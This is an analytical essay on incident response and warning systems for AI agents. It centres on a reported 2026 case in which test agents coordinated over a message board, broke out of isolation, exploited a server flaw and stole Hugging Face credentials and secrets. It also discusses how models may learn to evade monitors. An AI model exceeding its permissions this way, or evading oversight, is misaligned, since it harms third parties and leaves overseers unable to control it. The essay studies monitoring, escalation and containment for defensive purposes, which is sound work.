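The claim also covers only the alert, and staff did receive an alert on 27 June. To find out whether the new monitor would have changed the outcome, OpenAI could run a fixed version of it over transcripts from July and several randomly chosen weeks. Reviewers who did not know which week each alert came from could then decide whether to stop the work. This would measure false alarms and human decisions as well as the monitor's recall. The reviewers would have to be people who had not followed the incident, since anyone who had would probably recognise the July transcripts.

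### How many similar alerts were harmless

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, after it has happened, as more predictable than it was. The Hoover Institution warns that people can reach simplistic conclusions when they look back at the evidence before an attack without the other information available at the time. The same risk applies to a headline such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The headline is accurate, but it omits how many similar signs OpenAI saw that were not followed by a breach.

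Suppose OpenAI's research systems produce a harmless alert of similar seriousness every two weeks on average, at random times. Someone looking back over the six weeks before any date would find at least one such alert 95% of the time and at least three alerts 58% of the time. They could then describe the alerts as repeated warnings of an event, even though the alerts had nothing to do with it.

Whether staff were wrong to let the run continue on 27 June depends on how many similar alerts were harmless, and nobody has published that number. In the earlier example, a pause is worthwhile if the probability of a serious break-in is above 1%. If one in 20 alerts like that of 27 June leads to such a break-in, letting the run continue was a clear mistake. If only one in 500 does, stopping the run every time would do more harm than good, and the staff made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.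 OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight", but does not say whether its staff should have responded differently given what they knew.

The defence that the warnings are clear only in hindsight is strong for the team in May, which saw agents breaking rules but no attack on anyone. It is weaker for the decision on 27 June, because responders had confirmed that supposedly isolated agents were communicating and moving through the network. It is weakest for the restart on 7 July. By then, responders had established that agents had taken control of a server, so they knew the alert was real. They did not know whether the repairs would hold, but the agents had just found a flaw unknown to both OpenAI and the server's maker, which was a good reason to expect that they could find another.

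A developer can reduce the problem by recording every serious alert, along with the evidence available at the time, the responder's estimate of the probability of harm, the decision and the outcome. After a year, the developer would know what share of similar alerts preceded real harm, provided the record included the alerts that came to nothing. Publishing totals for each type of alert would let outsiders judge individual decisions more fairly without revealing how to evade the monitor. The work is tedious, and companies may fear that a written estimate of 5% will look bad in court if the harm occurs.

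### Severity levels, decision rights and the 30-minute rule

An escalation rule sets in advance who receives which alerts and what happens next. OpenAI announced several such rules after the incident and was still developing some of them when it published its report in August 2026.

The company is defining severity levels for signs of misbehaviour, such as attempts to get around a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. Each level will have a set response, and the most severe alerts already page someone at any hour. The system is meant to make escalation depend less on whether the person who sees a sign finds it worrying. Under such a system, the team that saw the message board in May would have had instructions to report it.

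The developer has to assign severity levels before knowing what a behaviour will lead to. The first message on the board, on 12 May, only asked whether another agent could upload a missing file. Rating such a message as severe means engineers will get calls at night about missing files, but if it is rated as minor, the report may stay with the team that finds it, as happened in May. Lists of levels also tend to describe the last incident, and new kinds of behaviour will fit none of the entries. The developer therefore needs a level for activity that nobody can explain, and someone has to spend time investigating it.

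OpenAI also plans to name who decides whether to pause work, isolate a system, notify a victim or restart afterwards. This addresses the danger Schelling described, that everyone assumes somebody else is responsible. The decision to restart matters as much as the decision to stop, because the intrusion followed a restart. A named decision maker who is asleep or travelling can delay a response, so each needs a deputy with the same authority. Someone who is also responsible for finishing the tests on time has a reason to let them run, while someone responsible only for safety loses nothing from an unnecessary pause and may order too many.

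Under the strictest new rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor surfaces worrying activity. If the safety, security and research teams are paged and cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody judged it necessary to stop. Under the new rule, the teams should stop work even if they are unsure whether the alert is real.

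This leads to many unnecessary pauses. Suppose the teams receive 20 severe alerts a week, of which one is real, and they can clear 60% of the false ones within half an hour. They will then pause work about 8.6 times a week, and 7.6 of those pauses will be unnecessary. If each lasts four hours, about 30 hours of harmless work will be lost each week. By the earlier formula this may still be worthwhile, because about 12% of the pauses stop something real. But researchers who lose those hours will press for a higher alert threshold, which would lower recall.

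The rule would not always be fast enough. On 11 July, agents posted working Hugging Face credentials to the message board 26 minutes after they first obtained confidential data. If notification and a decision had each taken the full 30 minutes, they would have come too late to prevent this, but ten hours before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But OpenAI linked that alert to ExploitGym only later, so at 12:33 the responders may not have known which work to pause. They could have stopped everything, but that would have disrupted much more work. The company is therefore building tools to identify and stop tests by type, and a system that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the page. The automatic system could end a harmless test that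 has been running for days because someone missed a phone call.

The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a false alert. On 27 June the security tool correctly reported that agents were probing the network, but a responder could still have called the alert false because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe things. If the rule allows that answer, teams under pressure to finish their work will often give it. OpenAI can prevent this by requiring the responder to show that the activity stayed within the limits of the test, not merely that a test caused it. Showing this takes longer, so more alerts will still be unresolved after 30 minutes and more harmless tests will stop.

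## Whether surprise can be prevented, and how to plan for a miss

OpenAI's new escalation rules respond to the failures of one summer. Governments have also reformed their warning systems after major surprises and then been surprised again. Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable because many of their causes are dilemmas that no reform can remove. If the same is true of AI monitoring, developers have to plan for harm that their monitors miss as well as try to catch more of it.

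### Why Betts thought failure inevitable

Most evidence of a coming attack also fits a harmless explanation, so analysts' conclusions depend partly on what they already believe. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a planning session at which American officers tried to define an unambiguous warning of war. After more than 90 minutes, they were no closer to agreement.

Analysts who report weaker signs miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. If those false alarms lead leaders to stop responding to warnings, a more sensitive system may protect them less.

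Betts found that the usual organisational remedies either demand more time than leaders have or create new problems while solving old ones. Preparing for the worst case every time is expensive and may provoke the enemy. Leaders can easily discount a devil's advocate, whose job is to disagree. Merging agencies brings the evidence together but removes second opinions, which Israel's ministers lacked in 1973.

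Opponents also adapt to what watchers look for. Copple describes how Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s, which led Israeli analysts to expect a build-up of troops there. Two days before the 1973 war, Egypt appeared to send 20,000 reservists home. Israeli intelligence was watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a large bombing campaign, but Egypt had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in such a campaign and planned to cross the canal with ground forces instead.

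Betts mostly blamed leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits this view. American and British intelligence services warned of it three months ahead, but according to Copple the invasion still surprised Germany and France because they refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

These premises make it likely that some warnings will always fail, but they don't show how many. The claim that failure is inevitable is consistent with a service that misses one attack in 100 and with one that misses half.

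### What prevented attacks show

Ariel Levite challenged the argument in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American codebreakers learned where and roughly when Japan would attack, and the US Navy was waiting. Levite argued that the evidence before Pearl Harbor had been much poorer. On this view, ambiguity can come from a shortage of good sources, and better sources reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. At Midway, leaders also acted on a good warning, even though the enemy was trying to hide its plans. But the two countries were already at war, so nobody had to persuade American commanders that Japan might attack.

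Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compares attacks that succeeded with attacks that intelligence helped to prevent. According to START, a research consortium on terrorism, he disputes three common explanations of failure: that analysts did not connect the evidence, that they lacked imagination, and that they lacked long-range intelligence about the big picture. Dahl thinks prevention depends on warnings precise enough to act on and leaders ready to heed them. Betts's objections to reorganising analysis therefore matter less, because an intelligence service can look for more specific evidence without reorganising. Even an opponent who adapts has to communicate and prepare, which can leave such evidence.

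Copple's advice that military planners stop relying on unambiguous warning is compatible with Dahl's account, though the two seem opposed. Dahl explains what has moved leaders to act, while Copple recommends what they should do when precise evidence never arrives.

Successes are hard to count because many stay secret. A review of Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* in Æther-ASOR quotes an old saying among intelligence officers that every event is either an operational success or an intelligence failure. If a service stops 80 of 100 plots, but only 15 of those 80 become public along with all 20 successful attacks, the public record shows 20 failures in 35 cases, or 57%, although the true failure rate is 20%.

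The record of prevented attacks can also mislead, by making surprise look easier to prevent than it is. Careless plotters leave more specific evidence, and some of them would have failed without any intervention. Dahl's comparison is good evidence that precise warnings help, but it can't show that such warnings were available before the attacks that succeeded.

### Degrees of success and the warning that looks false

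A warning can also partly succeed. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) rates warnings by degree on the quality of the analysis, how well the warning was passed on within the organisation, and how leaders responded. Rating OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion this way separates faults in analysis, communication and response.

| Dimension | Late May | 27 June |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical: was the warning clear, accurate and timely? | Partly. A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet | Partly. Responders saw agents probing the network but apparently not that they had administrator access |
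| Process: did it reach the right people? | No. Leaders responsible for the response still did not know in early July | Partly. It reached on-call staff but not those leaders |
| Political: did decision makers accept it and act? | They had no warning to act on | No. On-call staff let the run continue |

Improving one aspect of a warning system can weaken another. Analysts who wait for better evidence leave less time to respond. Copple notes that secrecy before Pearl Harbor protected sources but kept the Navy's warning of war from Army intelligence in Hawaii.

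Ikani applies the typology to British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and EU warnings before Russia annexed Crimea. The evidence comes mainly from 23 public records. Ikani chose these cases to illustrate the typology, partly because they were well documented, so they don't test whether organisations that use it give better warnings.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because the target is now on alert, the prediction appears to have been wrong. The same can happen when a developer stops an agent in time. Suppose the developer pauses an agent after each of 100 alarms, and ten of those pauses prevent a break-in. The record will show 100 alarms and no break-ins. Someone who ignored the pauses and applied the rule of three would conclude that at most 3% of such alarms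 are real, although the true share is 10%. The developer might then raise the alarm threshold and fail to stop the next break-in.

After an alarm, an AI developer can sometimes find out what the stopped agents would have done by copying them into a sealed environment with imitation outside systems and letting the copies continue. If six of 20 copies try to break into those systems, the alarm was probably justified. If none do, that is weaker evidence that the alarm was false, because the agents may have recognised the imitation.

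### How far the argument applies to AI systems

Ambiguous evidence is less of a problem for a developer than for an intelligence service. A developer can log its agents' actions, read much of their reasoning and replay a task, but an intelligence service cannot rerun an enemy's preparations. These advantages help only if the developer uses them, and in July OpenAI was not monitoring the test agents' reasoning.

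Any single monitor still involves a trade-off between missed harm and false alarms. An independent second check eases this trade-off but requires more resources. Organisational remedies are at least as burdensome for a company as for a government, and company leaders are short of time too.

People who misuse AI systems adapt to monitoring, as any opponent does. A model may also adapt through training, without any plan to deceive. If a developer penalises only the misbehaviour that its monitor catches, the model may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses.

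Leaders' reluctance to act may be the hardest problem to remove. A developer can stop its own agents with a command, whereas no government can stop an enemy army that way. But stopping the agents hurts the developer, for example by delaying a release, while other people may suffer most of the harm if the agents keep running.

Agents also act faster than armies, and thousands can run at once. Some participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may develop faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If they are right, being able to stop an agent helps only if part of the response is automatic. A developer should be able to prevent a larger share of failures than an intelligence service can, but may have less time to respond to the rest.

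### When to act on an ambiguous warning

As explained earlier, acting on a warning is worthwhile when the probability *p* that the danger is real exceeds the cost *C* of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. Often, acting averts only a share *a* of the damage *D*. The expected losses are then

without acting: *pD*

with acting: *C* + *p*(1 − *a*)*D*

Acting is better when the second figure is lower, which simplifies to

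*p* > *C* / (*aD*)

If a pause costs $1 million and would avert half of a $200 million loss, it is worth its cost when the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real, so staff who are 98% sure that the alert is false would still be right to pause.

The threshold is lower for cheaper actions. Suppose a full day's pause costs the $1 million, and staff can find out within an hour whether the alert is real. An hour's pause costs about $42,000, so it is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.04%. Where possible, the developer should stop the work briefly while staff investigate, instead of letting it run until they are sure.

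The rule also works for repeated alarms if each pause remains equally effective. A hundred alarms a year, each with a 2% chance of being real, would cost $100 million in pauses and avert $200 million in losses on average. But if staff become careless after many false alarms, and each pause averts only a fifth of the damage instead of half, the threshold rises to 2.5% and the pauses cost more than they save. The developer therefore has to include any loss of effectiveness in later pauses in the cost of a false alarm. Staff should also lower their estimate of the probability that an alarm is real if they have already traced the same alarm to a harmless cause.

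The rule doesn't account for the combined risk behind many weak alarms. Suppose 1,000 alarms a year each have a 0.5% chance of being real. No single alarm justifies a pause, but together they imply five disasters a year, with total losses of $1 billion. Pausing every time would cost $1 billion and prevent only $500 million of those losses. The developer then needs a cheaper precaution or a safer system, or should stop running the system.

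Some losses, such as deaths, have no agreed price. Treating them as infinite would let any alarm justify any cost, so a developer can instead work backwards from the cost of a precaution. If the chance of harm is one in 1,000, refusing a $1 million pause makes sense only if the pause would avert less than $1 billion of harm. Leaders can decide whether they accept that implication without agreeing on an exact price. If they cannot estimate the probability either, a fixed rule to stop is more dependable than a calculation based on two guesses.

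The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the developer would have borne only 5% of the $100 million in averted losses, the pause saves it $5 million. Its threshold is then 20%, compared with 1% when everyone's losses count. A company that correctly weighs only its own losses would therefore ignore many alarms it should act on.

### Limiting the harm after a miss

Even a good rule for acting on warnings cannot help when no warning comes. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies from four other countries published advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The advice, as TinyFish quotes it, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

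Containment limits how far an undetected failure can spread. If one password opens 1,000 customer accounts, an agent that steals it can reach them all. If the developer divides the accounts evenly among 20 passwords, stealing one exposes 50 accounts. The division fails if all 20 passwords are stored together, which is another common cause of failure.

Making an action reversible for a limited time helps only if people notice a mistake before that time runs out. Keeping deleted files for a week doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion for two. Of the known detection delays in the 2026 incidents, only Hugging Face's own, about two days, was shorter than a week. Some harms also can't be reversed. After a data theft, a developer can cancel stolen passwords but can't make stolen medical records private again.

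Staged access limits the number of people exposed while the developer learns. Suppose a new model version causes harm in one session in 100,000, and the developer recognises every case. If 1% of a million daily sessions use the new version for a week, the developer has a 50% chance of seeing at least one case. At 10% of sessions, the chance rises to 99.9%, and the expected number of harmful sessions is seven, compared with 70 in a full release. A small trial can still miss harms that depend on scale. A few agents running together might never have cooperated as hundreds did in July.

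Triggers agreed beforehand, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, reduce arguments during an emergency. But a list of triggers can create false confidence. Copple describes Israel's "conception" in 1973 as an informal checklist of what would count as warning, and Egypt attacked without meeting it. People should be obliged to act when a trigger's conditions are met, but they should never dismiss other evidence because those conditions haven't been met.

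Rehearsal shows whether people can carry out the plan. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes a Google exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which staff act out incidents based on real ones. A version that prepares staff for a miss could begin with a call from a victim and no alert from any monitor. Staff would then have to work out which agents to stop. Japan AISI, the government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend entire systems unnecessarily.

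### Guidance published in 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directs US agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

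The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. They exclude actions caused by an attacker's instructions. A monitor often can't tell at first who prompted an action, so a developer should contain the agent before deciding whether the definition applies.

Several of the practices address weaknesses that the July intrusion exposed:

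- **Before a run:** use machines that serve one run only, restrict communication between agents, and route any necessary network access through a monitored gateway. Expect agents to find security flaws frequently.
- **During a run:** keep agents away from the monitors and their logs, plant tripwires, and test the monitors against deliberate attacks.
- **After an alert:** shut down affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and preserve the evidence.
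- **Before a restart:** check that the monitors and shutdown controls work, and show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the shutdown rules should also cover control failures and monitors that stop working or are tampered with. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that investigators should have people verify the key facts and use models from a different family than the one involved in the incident. After an incident during training, developers should avoid recovering in a way that reinforces the behaviour or makes it harder to detect.

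The practices draw on existing cybersecurity guidance, NIST's experience of testing advanced models and feedback from an expert group, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These are reasonable sources for advice, but none of them measures whether developers who follow it have fewer or less serious incidents. Developers who follow the advice to replay an incident should also test variants of the attack, because a control that stops the original may not stop them.

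Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims exposed. Under the guidance, developers should notify affected parties, share timelines and transcripts with them, and create channels for outsiders to report problems. But these steps are voluntary unless a law requires them, and a developer can notify victims only after it has noticed the harm. Organisations that an agent might attack therefore still need their own monitoring.

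Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cover monitoring after release, which the October practices treat as secondary. They propose 20 guidelines under five principles: monitoring should be continuous, calibrated, traceable, able to record an incident's impact, and protective of privacy. For example, a developer should set a target for average detection delay and call in outside auditors if it misses the target. It should also recalibrate monitors after every major model update. Rules that suppress duplicate alerts must never hide severe ones or a new kind of anomaly.

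The guidelines come from standards, regulations and earlier research, and Sidhu and colleagues have not tested them as a set. The evidence is strongest for combining automated monitors with reports from people. In a study they cite of generative AI cloud services, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered faults in running services, so the share could be quite different for incidents in which agents exceed their permissions.

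In a comparison of 11 AI developers' published safety policies, six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and only two described a way to trace a model's outputs after they leave the company's own products. The companies may do more than they publish.

Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that their principles conflict. Detailed logs make an incident easier to reconstruct but expose more about users. Collecting less data to protect privacy may leave investigators unable to judge how many people an incident harmed.

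Developers can learn from near misses before harm occurs. The October practices define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one, and recommend that developers voluntarily share such cases with the government. A developer that pauses in time can then record a near miss instead of a false alarm, so a warning that prevented harm is less likely to look wrong. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses. California's law covers some dangerous behaviour before any harm occurs, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring and thereby materially increasing catastrophic risk. It does not cover such deception in a test designed to provoke it.
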